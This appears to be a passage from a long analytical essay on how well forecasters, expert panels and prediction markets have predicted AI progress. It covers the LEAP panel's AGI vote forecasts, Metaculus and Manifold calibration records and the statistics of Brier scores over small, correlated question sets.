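After the tournament, the organisers sent participants a follow-up survey with several definitions of advanced AI. Participants answered between November 2022 and February 2023, without teams or rewards for accuracy. AGI again meant AI that fully replaces human labour at low cost or changes the world as profoundly. "Transformative AI" meant that the world's economic output in some year would exceed its previous annual high by more than 15%. Another question covered the same growth threshold, with a later deadline and no mention of transformative AI.

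| Median probability | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 25% | 20% |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | 3.8% | 16% | 15% |
| Growth above 15% in some year by 2100 | 3% | 10% | 5% |
| Number who answered | 78 | 58–59 | 23 |

The superforecasters' probability fell by more than two thirds when the definition changed from replacing labour to very fast growth. The two answers are consistent, because AI could replace workers without the economy growing by 15% in a year, but a phrase like "superforecasters expect AGI" means little without a definition. In the tournament, about 30 of the same superforecasters had given a 21% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050, which is higher than the 13% that all 78 gave to AGI by 2070, despite the earlier deadline.

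The last two forecasts in the table do contradict each other. They concern the same growth threshold, yet all three groups gave the later deadline a lower probability. If every respondent had been consistent, the medians could not have been in that order. Perhaps the term "transformative AI" made people imagine an AI boom, while the plain growth question reminded them that the world economy has never grown so fast. Whatever the reason, people chosen for their accuracy were as open to this kind of framing as the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys.

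The growth forecast also shows how unreliable a very small group can be. Five AI experts in the tournament gave a median probability of 25% that growth would exceed 15% by 2100, while 23 AI experts in the follow-up gave 5%.

### How the tournament's AI forecasts scored

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities that participants gave to the four AI results that occurred. Three are scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (knowledge of 57 subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts). The fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

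| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, but the experts gave the actual results two to four times as much probability as the other group did. It is unremarkable for one event to happen after being given a 9% chance. Four surprises would be strong evidence of poor calibration if they were independent, but better language models probably produced all of them.

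The forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture far more than they did. The experts on those subjects were further off than the superforecasters. Specialists have done better so far on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, so the tournament doesn't show whether organisers should generally recruit good forecasters or specialists.

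Combining forecasts helped, as the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple methods, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend, and even the median forecast did not beat the extended trend. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, these methods did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly.

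The organisers had also hoped to use accuracy on short-term questions to tell whose long-term forecasts to trust. They found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. A forecaster's good record to 2025 is therefore little reason to prefer their estimates for 2100.

### Recruiting the LEAP panel

In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members answer five or six questions about AI roughly every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys, answered by 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The organisers wanted experts policymakers would be likely to consult. They drew up lists of much-cited computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers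 to reach people a survey of conference authors misses.

Of the 4,013 people on the lists, 280 (7%) took part. (Invitees probably recommended most of the other experts.) The rate was 11% for policy researchers and 3.5% for industry. At 7%, the factor √((1 − f)/f) in Meng's identity is 3.6, compared with 2.4 for the 2023 AI Impacts survey, so the same correlation between opinion and willingness to answer would produce an error about 50% larger.

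The sample leaned towards people with ties to effective altruism, who made up 28% of respondents but only 14% of those invited. They were 2.3 times as likely to take part as people without such ties. The organisers defined ties broadly, including anyone who works on AI safety. Staff of the leading AI laboratories were underrepresented, at 8% of respondents compared with 18% of invitees.

Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by weighting respondents so that the panel resembled the original list in age, experience, gender, education, continent, laboratory employment and ties to effective altruism. The main results hardly changed, which is good evidence that the surplus of effective altruists did not drive them. But if the laboratory employees who joined are more sceptical than those who ignored the invitation, giving them more weight doesn't correct for that difference.

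Paying panelists seems to have led them to put more thought into their answers. Experts receive $2,000 a year for answering every survey, and the organisers add prizes for accuracy under a proper scoring rule. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90. AI Impacts estimated 16 minutes for its much longer questionnaire. Even so, the organisers had to discard a question about AI in schools because so many panelists had misread it.

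Following the same people over time, as a fixed panel does, also helps to separate real changes of mind from noise, as Sarma and colleagues point out. On Metaculus, an open website, a few dozen newcomers can move the median by years. In LEAP, 264 experts and superforecasters rated the impact they expected AI to have by 2040 in both the first survey and the eighth, about nine months later. On the scale they used, 7 is a "technology of the decade" and 8 a "technology of the century". The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Newcomers can't explain those increases, though people who left the panel might have moved differently.

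The organisers also ask each panelist for a range on many questions, which lets them measure how much of the spread comes from individual uncertainty and how much from disagreement among panelists. In the first three surveys, each accounted for about half.

### AGI by majority vote

Panelists made their forecasts about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

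This milestone is easier than HLMI in the AI Impacts surveys, since it excludes physical work and the machine can cost more than a person. But it covers "every" occupation, so a system that outperformed nearly all lawyers, programmers and accountants would still fall short if it did poorly at one unusual office job. A footnote in the same article instead defines the milestone as outperforming the best humans on "the vast majority of non-physical work tasks", which requires a higher level of performance but doesn't require covering every occupation.

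Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that such a system exists, and then the year in which they expected this to happen if it did. They were therefore forecasting only indirectly when the system would exist. Like Manifold's polls, this method can always produce an answer, because a vote settles the question. It improves on those polls because voters have a written definition and the organisers know who the voters are.

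A forecast of the panel's vote is still a forecast of opinion. If a system met the definition in 2045 but nobody had tested it in every occupation, the panel might not reach a majority until 2050. The panel could also vote yes too early if members judge by general impression. In 2025 the organisers planned to run surveys for at least three years, so a vote in 2050 would need a panel that lasts much longer. Most of its members would be different by then, so today's panelists are predicting the judgement of people who have not yet been chosen.

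A forecast of a vote is easy to misinterpret, as happened with an earlier LEAP question. In the first survey, panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each of three scenarios as the best description of AI progress by the end of 2030. The average expert predicted 23% for the "rapid" scenario, and Murphy and colleagues originally reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that a share of votes is not a probability. Someone who is certain that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid" should answer 30%, even if she sees no chance of that scenario winning. The institute later corrected the wording. The 2026 AGI question avoids this problem because panelists gave the probability that a majority would agree.

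The critics also disliked the scenarios. Even in the "slow" one, AI completes about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and no option describes less progress. One of the paper's authors replied that panelists only had to choose the best match, so "slow" also covers anything slower. He added that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. People who disagree that much about the present could look at the same system and vote differently on whether it is AGI.

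### What the median year of 2050 means

The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority would agree before 2100. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. A headline such as "experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree this century.

Multiplying the experts' conditional chances by 0.8 restores it.

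| Year | Chance by then, if agreement comes before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance of agreement by 2050 is therefore 40%. It reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%, halfway between the median and the upper quartile. This puts the unconditional median at about 2057, seven years later than the published one. If the superforecasters' forecast has a similar shape, their median moves from 2047 to about 2054.

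The late end moves much further, because the overall chance reaches 75% only when the conditional chance is almost 94%, which happens well after 2065 and possibly not until the 2090s.

The calculation treats the medians as the views of one typical expert, but the institute took the median of each answer separately. Suppose one expert gives a 95% chance and a median year of 2035, a second gives 80% and 2070, and a third gives 40% and 2050. The medians are again 80% and 2050, but only the first expert thinks agreement by 2057 is more likely than not. The second reaches an even chance some time after 2070, and the third never does. So the true unconditional median could be later than 2057, or earlier if the experts with early dates are also the most confident.

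### Where the panel was too slow

LEAP's near-term forecasts have begun to resolve. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, panelists forecast the best score that any AI would achieve on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years earlier than the median expert had expected.

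The benchmark's problems change over time, and GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the set for the third quarter of 2025. Later models might do worse on a harder set, but the Forecasting Research Institute will count the best result, so the question can't resolve below 33%. A reader commented that the set had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems.

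With only 15 problems, a model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more by luck about one time in twenty. When developers test many models, the best score will usually include some luck. The experts were probably too cautious, but the difference between 14% and 33% is only about three problems.

A forecast from the April and May survey also looks too low. METR estimates the length of software tasks that an AI can complete with 80% success, measured by the time a human expert needs. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. A further increase of 10% in the remaining seven months would be enough to reach the median forecast.

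The experts' median date for a time of eight hours was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, the superforecasters had expected slower progress than the experts.

These misses are a reason to suspect that 2050 is too late, but they don't show by how much. Solving programming problems is much narrower than outperforming professionals in every office job, and a model can improve quickly at programming while one hard-to-automate occupation delays the broader milestone. The panel may therefore have judged the difficulty of replacing professionals well even though it misjudged the benchmarks. LEAP's organisers plan to compare the long-range forecasts of their most accurate panelists with everyone else's, but in the 2022 tournament short-run accuracy was almost unrelated to long-run beliefs.

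## How well forecasts on AI questions have been calibrated

Metaculus has the longest record of resolved AI questions. People who examined it between 2021 and 2023 drew opposite conclusions from similar numbers. Some found no sign of poor calibration, while others thought the forecasts were little better than saying 50% every time.

### Metaculus's AI questions up to 2021

In July 2021, a volunteer researcher published on the Effective Altruism Forum an analysis of 259 Metaculus questions about AI, most of which were still open. He used the community prediction from a quarter of the way through each question's life to avoid giving the crowd credit for answers that had become obvious.

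Of the resolved questions, 41 were about whether some development would happen by a given date less than a year away. The crowd's Brier score on them was 0.203, which is what a perfectly calibrated crowd with the same forecasts would have expected. But the forecasts implied that 17 or 18 of the developments would happen, and only 11 did.

Both results are possible because errors in the same direction can have opposite effects on the Brier score. When a development doesn't happen, the score is better than expected if the forecast was 30% and worse than expected if it was 70%. Here the two effects cancelled, so the matching scores are not evidence of good calibration.

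If the forecasts were right and the outcomes independent, the chance that 11 or fewer developments would happen was only about 2.5%. The researcher still considered this weak evidence that the crowd expected too much progress, because AI developments tend to happen together. An average correlation of just 0.05 between the outcomes would raise the 2.5% to about 12%. Some questions also depended on things other than what AI could do. Sometimes nobody seemed to have attempted the task, and in one case a system met the technical requirements but nobody had submitted the result to a journal, which the rules required.

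A forecaster who gave every development a 27% chance, matching the share that did happen, would have scored 0.196, slightly better than the crowd. Nobody knew that share beforehand, but the comparison suggests that the crowd could hardly tell which developments would happen.

The crowd did worse on questions with numerical answers. The true value should have fallen between the forecast's quartiles on about eight of the 16 questions, but it did so on only two. If the questions were independent, a calibrated crowd would do that badly about one time in 500. Half of the errors were toward faster progress and half toward slower progress, so the crowd was overconfident but not biased in either direction.

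### The dispute of 2023

In March 2023, a forum user pointed out that, by Metaculus's own statistics, the community prediction had a Brier score of 0.237 on AI questions, compared with 0.126 on all questions. The user described the AI forecasts as close to random. Metaculus (2023) replied on 30 May with *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*, which covered resolved questions from all of Metaculus's AI categories instead of the subset behind the 0.237 score. These included 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 whose answer was a number or a date.

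| | Yes-or-no questions (Brier score) | Numbers and dates (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Uninformed baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The Metaculus Prediction combined the same users' forecasts but gave more weight to people with good records and pushed the result away from 50%. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to forecasts of quantities. Such a forecast implies a probability that the answer will fall below each possible value, and the CRPS averages the Brier scores of these probabilities.

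Metaculus concluded that its users did better on questions about quantities than on yes-or-no questions. But the baseline for quantities spreads probability evenly over all permitted answers. That baseline can be easy to beat, because question writers often allow extreme values that few people expect.

Metaculus also simulated how much luck could affect the score. It took the average community prediction on each of the 64 questions as the true probability, drew random outcomes many times and scored the forecasts against them. Nearly a quarter of the simulated scores were worse than the actual score of 0.207, even though the simulated crowd was perfectly calibrated. The actual score is therefore consistent with perfect calibration but doesn't establish it, and Metaculus didn't claim that it did.

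The forum user also compared the accuracy of forecasts as they stood at different times before resolution. The table gives Brier scores, with the number of questions in brackets.

| Time before resolution | AI, community prediction | AI, Metaculus Prediction | All subjects, community prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 0.198 (46) | 0.128 (46) | 0.092 (1,710) |
| One month | 0.205 (40) | 0.142 (40) | 0.112 (1,463) |
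| Six months | 0.240 (21) | 0.119 (21) | 0.127 (777) |
| One year | 0.254 (13) | 0.107 (13) | 0.145 (334) |
| Three years | 0.292 (1) | 0.007 (1) | 0.133 (57) |
| Five years | – | – | 0.278 (8) |

A year ahead, the community prediction on AI questions was no better than forecasting 50% on every question. Each row includes only questions that were open for that long, so the 13 questions in the one-year row may have been harder than the rest. The Metaculus Prediction did far better on the same 13, but newspapers usually quote the community prediction.

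The two assessments of Metaculus are compatible because a calibrated forecaster can still score poorly. A calibrated forecaster who always said either 71% or 29% would expect a score of 0.207. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts may have been calibrated but still given readers little information about which events would happen.

"Close to random" nevertheless understates the crowd's performance on the full set of 64 questions. Confident forecasts unrelated to the outcomes score much worse than 0.25. If forecasts are typically 25 points from 50% and the outcomes are coin tosses, the expected score is 0.31, and scoring 0.207 on 64 independent questions would take extraordinary luck. The crowd therefore knew something about the outcomes, though not much more than how often such events happen.

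### What 13 or 64 questions can show

The role of luck follows from the Brier score of a single question. For a calibrated forecast of p, the squared gap is either (1 − p)² or p². The two values differ by 1 − 2p, so the standard deviation of the squared gap is

√(p(1 − p)) × |1 − 2p|.

For a calibrated forecast on a yes/no question, the standard deviation of the Brier score is zero at 50%, 0.18 at 70% and 0.24 at both 80% and 90%. With 0.2 as a typical value, the average score over n independent questions has a standard error of 0.2/√n.

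| Questions | Standard error | Score | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.055 | 0.254 | 0.15 to 0.36 |
| 64 | 0.025 | 0.207 | 0.16 to 0.26 |

The range for the 13 questions runs from roughly the year-ahead score on all subjects to a score much worse than 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50%. The range for the 64 questions just includes 0.25. With about 85 independent questions and the same score, the range would have excluded it.

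Miscalibration is much harder to detect this way. It would take about 1,500 questions to distinguish a forecaster who is ten points too high every time from an unlucky one. The 2021 study compared the number of events that happened with the number forecast, which is a far more sensitive test for this kind of bias.

All of these figures assume independent questions, but one new model can settle a dozen benchmark questions, and a shortage of chips can delay progress on all of them. If the scores on any two questions have a correlation of r, then n questions are worth only

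n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, the 64 questions are worth about nine and the 13 are worth about six. Even a million would be worth no more than ten. The margin of error around 0.207 grows from 0.05 to about 0.13. Metaculus drew each outcome independently in its simulation, so it understated how far luck could move the score in either direction.

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, found a similar effect in data on 353 million trades at Kalshi and Polymarket. Many trades concern the same event, so they succeed or fail together. Allowing for this made the standard errors about 50 times as large as they would be if every trade were independent. That is equivalent to having 2,500 times fewer observations, so the 58.7 million Kalshi trades in the calibration analysis provide about as much information as roughly 23,000 independent ones.

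The 2024 US presidential race is an extreme case. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports average daily Brier scores of 0.166 for Polymarket and 0.185 for Kalshi on the national result. Both averages depend on a single outcome, so the difference shows little more than that Polymarket's traders were more confident that Donald Trump would win.

### Benchmarks and everything else

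Forecasters can score near 0.2 whether they expect AI to progress too quickly or too slowly. In 2019, the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) commissioned a Metaculus tournament with prizes to forecast AI progress. By June 2023, 69 of the tournament's 111 questions had resolved unambiguously, and Open Philanthropy (2023) published an analysis of where the true values fell within the forecasts.

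Across all 69 questions, the forecasts showed no sign of overall bias, but only because errors in opposite directions offset each other. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures such as technology companies' share prices, but that error could be due to chance.

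This is consistent with AI improving quickly on tests while its wider effects lag behind. However, Open Philanthropy doubts that all of the other measures track AI progress. Some of the computing questions concerned supercomputers used mainly for scientific simulations, and the number of papers posted in six months depends heavily on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also closed before or soon after ChatGPT came out.

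The forecasts were not very accurate. On a logarithmic score where zero means no better than an even spread of probability, they averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus. Accuracy didn't improve with the number of forecasters, which ranged from 25 to 100. When the crowd was too optimistic, it was often far off. The true value fell below the forecast's 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and 50th percentiles. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, it would have fallen between the 10th and 50th four times as often as below the 10th.

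A more recent test comes from a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025 (Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Most of them came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, according to *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a review by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI. Half of all respondents expected HLMI by 2030, so they were far from a cross-section of AI researchers.

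| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
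| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Epoch AI judged the benchmark forecasts mostly right. Four of the five results were above the median forecast, and forecasts erred in the same direction in Open Philanthropy's analysis, the 2022 tournament and the LEAP panel, but five related benchmarks are weak evidence of a bias. Respondents also underestimated revenue by almost half, which is a counterexample to the idea that forecasters exaggerate AI's effects outside the laboratory. One participant wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

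The survey's median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath was accurate, but it is less impressive because it must have depended heavily on people who answered after seeing the result of OpenAI's o3. OpenAI announced the model, which scored 24% on the benchmark, while the survey was open. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, that score already exceeded the median end-of-2025 forecast made before the announcement.

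Median forecasts close to the results also don't show that people's probabilities were calibrated. The survey included three yes-or-no questions on whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of its models' dangerous abilities. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three ratings, which gives the median forecasts a Brier score of 0.26, but three questions are far too few to judge calibration.

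### Markets by subject and volume

Manifold has many more resolved AI questions than Metaculus. A forum post from the summer of 2026, *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, covers 4,215 resolved markets with the tag "ai" and 962 with a tag for technical AI timelines. It compares each group's prices with a forecaster who knows only the share b of the group's markets that resolved to yes:

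skill = 1 − Brier score/(b(1 − b)).

A skill of 0 is no better than saying b every time, and 1 is perfect.

| | AI | Technical AI timelines | US politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share resolved to yes | 31.8% | 36.8% | 35.6% |
| Skill three days after opening | 0.165 | 0.156 | 0.253 |
| Skill halfway to resolution | 0.312 | 0.295 | 0.382 |
| Skill three days before resolution | 0.637 | 0.631 | 0.671 |

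For the AI markets, these skills correspond to Brier scores of about 0.18, 0.15 and 0.08. Manifold's traders clearly made better forecasts than the base rate, but most of their advantage came late. Across all subjects, the opening prices of markets that took a year to resolve predicted outcomes essentially no better than the base rate.

Those opening prices were also about eight points too high on average. An older critique, *Manifold Markets isn't very good*, had described a bias towards yes. Part of the eight points probably comes from about 6,000 markets on people's New Year's resolutions, only 16% of which resolved to yes, so the bias on AI questions may be smaller.

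These results are provisional. The post left out markets that had fewer than three traders or lasted less than a week, but nobody could have known which markets those would be when they opened. After a commenter pointed this out, the writer accepted the criticism and said he would withdraw the post. The later rows have a related problem, since a trader can't know that a market is three days from resolution when an event might settle it at any time.

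On Manifold, accuracy improved with trading volume, mostly over the first 1,000 mana and not at all beyond 10,000. Polymarket's figures suggest a steadier gain. A commenter on *PSA predictions markets often have very low liquidity* reports Brier scores of 0.09 for markets with up to $10,000 of volume, 0.07 for those between $25,000 and $100,000, and 0.02 for those above $1 million. Polymarket's contract on an AGI announcement had $78,000 of volume in June 2026, which would put it in the group with 0.07. But the larger markets may have scored better because their questions were easier.

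Le measured calibration by subject but did not include AI. On Kalshi, prices in political markets were off by an average of 11.7 percentage points, compared with only 0.8 in sports markets. Yet politics had the better Brier score, 0.119 against 0.185, because its outcomes were easier to predict. Forecasts on Metaculus's AI questions may show the reverse, with reasonable calibration but a poor Brier score.

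Kalshi's prices also tended to be too close to 50% when the contract had more than a month to run. Le describes this with a slope b that converts the odds implied by a price into the odds that match the results:

true odds = (odds from the price)^b.

This version leaves out a second term for a general lean towards yes or no. A slope of 1 means good calibration, and the average slope beyond one month was 1.32. At that slope, a price of 12 cents corresponds to a probability of about 7%, and 44 cents to 42%. The cost of tying up money would push long-dated prices in the same direction. But nobody has shown that the slope applies to AI contracts, and an average over everything beyond one month is weak evidence about a contract with four years to run.

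In political markets on Kalshi, prices in trades of more than 100 contracts were further from how often the predicted events happened than prices in single-contract trades. The pattern was not reliable on Polymarket, but the Kalshi result is a reason not to assume that large bets come from well-informed people.

### Questions that never enter the record

These studies include only questions with a definite answer. Open Philanthropy's analysis left out 42 of the tournament's 111 questions, and the Manifold post left out cancelled markets. AI Digest's survey lost its question on AI persuasion because OpenAI removed that category from its risk framework. In 2021, the person who wrote many of the overdue AI questions on Metaculus promised to resolve up to 40 of them within weeks, but eighteen months later he had not done so.

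The missing questions could change the results considerably. Suppose Metaculus had annulled 16 questions in addition to the 64 it scored, and the crowd would have scored 0.35 on them. Including them would have raised the overall Brier score from 0.207 to 0.236, which is worse. If the crowd had done well on them, the score would have improved, and nobody can tell which is more likely.

Broad questions about machine intelligence seem especially likely to drop out of the scored record because their criteria are the hardest to apply. Metaculus resolved its question on the Loebner silver medal as "Ambiguous" and annulled the one on AI outperforming human forecasters. On Kalshi, by contrast, 98.6% of the contracts past their closing date had a definite answer, according to Le. The scored record therefore consists mainly of questions with clear answers, such as benchmark results and share prices,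 which least resemble a question about AGI.

### Scoring a question that is still open

A question about when an event will happen can provide some evidence of calibration before it resolves. If the lower quartile of a forecast is December 2025, the forecast gives the event a 25% chance of happening by then, and one can score that probability once December has passed. The squared gap between the probability and the outcome is 0.06 if the event hasn't happened and 0.56 if it has. The CRPS is an average of such gaps across dates, so one can compute it for the dates that have passed and add the rest later.

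In spring 2023, the median forecast for weakly general AI was January 2026, and the question was still open after that date. The crowd had therefore given a 50% chance that no such system would arrive by then. If a sceptic had put that chance at 90%, the evidence would favour her forecast over the crowd's by 1.8 to 1. This advantage is modest and could still disappear, because the question may later resolve to a system that developers announced before January 2026.

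Lower-quartile dates that pass without the event also take a long time to add up to convincing evidence of miscalibration. For weakly general AI, the lower quartile has usually been about five months away. If a calibrated crowd gave a 25% chance of arrival in each of five successive five-month periods, there would be a 24% chance that it arrived in none of them. Over ten periods, or just over four years, the chance would be 6%.

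Until the event happens, partial scores always favour whoever named the latest date. They are fair only across a whole set of questions, including those that have already resolved. In the 2021 study, for example, Metaculus also had 41 AI questions about dates. Only seven had resolved, six earlier than the median forecast and five of them before the lower quartile. But a question with a median in 2040 can resolve by 2021 only if the event comes early, so these results are weak evidence that the crowd's forecasts were far too late.

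Counting the open questions too removes that distortion. Forecasters had given 11 of the 41 questions at least a 25% chance of resolving by the time of the study. Their probabilities imply that about six to eight of these should have resolved, but only four had. A fifth perhaps should have resolved too, according to comments on the question. If anything, forecasters had expected progress sooner than it came, the opposite of what the resolved questions alone suggest.

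### From next year's benchmarks to AGI

Forecasters with an excellent record on questions that close within a year might still be poorly calibrated on AGI dates. Sarma and colleagues argue that someone can be well calibrated on whether an AI will score above 90% on a named benchmark by a certain year but badly calibrated on when AI will reach human-level general intelligence. They also cite an analysis of 95 older predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from predictions that had already failed.

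One reason is that a small error about the pace of progress causes larger errors in the predicted dates of more distant milestones. If a forecaster thinks AI is advancing 25% faster than it is, she will place a milestone one year away about ten weeks too early, which could easily be mistaken for bad luck, and one 20 years away four years too early. She can also forecast next year mostly by extending a trend, but to forecast 2050 she has to judge whether the trend will continue and whether the things it measures are enough for AGI.

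The available data can't settle whether forecasts become less accurate as they look further ahead. Open Philanthropy found that forecasts about two years ahead were no less accurate than those less than a year ahead. Across questions on all subjects, Metaculus's community prediction scored about as well three years before resolution as one year before. It scored much worse at five years, but that result is based on only eight questions. None of this evidence extends to the decades that many AGI forecasts cover.

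AI Digest's survey is more direct evidence that accuracy on short-term questions doesn't carry over to AGI timelines. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about as well on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree about how much those scores mean. Its example is Eli Lifland, an author of the scenario *AI 2027*, whose median date for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. If both forecast benchmarks equally well, their records can't show whose AGI date is better.

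Metaculus concedes that a good record across AI questions doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular one, but replies that "for now, this is the best option we have". Checking the record is fair, because a crowd that did badly on questions about next year's benchmarks would deserve little trust on AGI. But a good short-term record can't confirm an AGI date in the 2030s or 2040s, because forecasters whose dates are decades apart can do equally well on the short-term questions.
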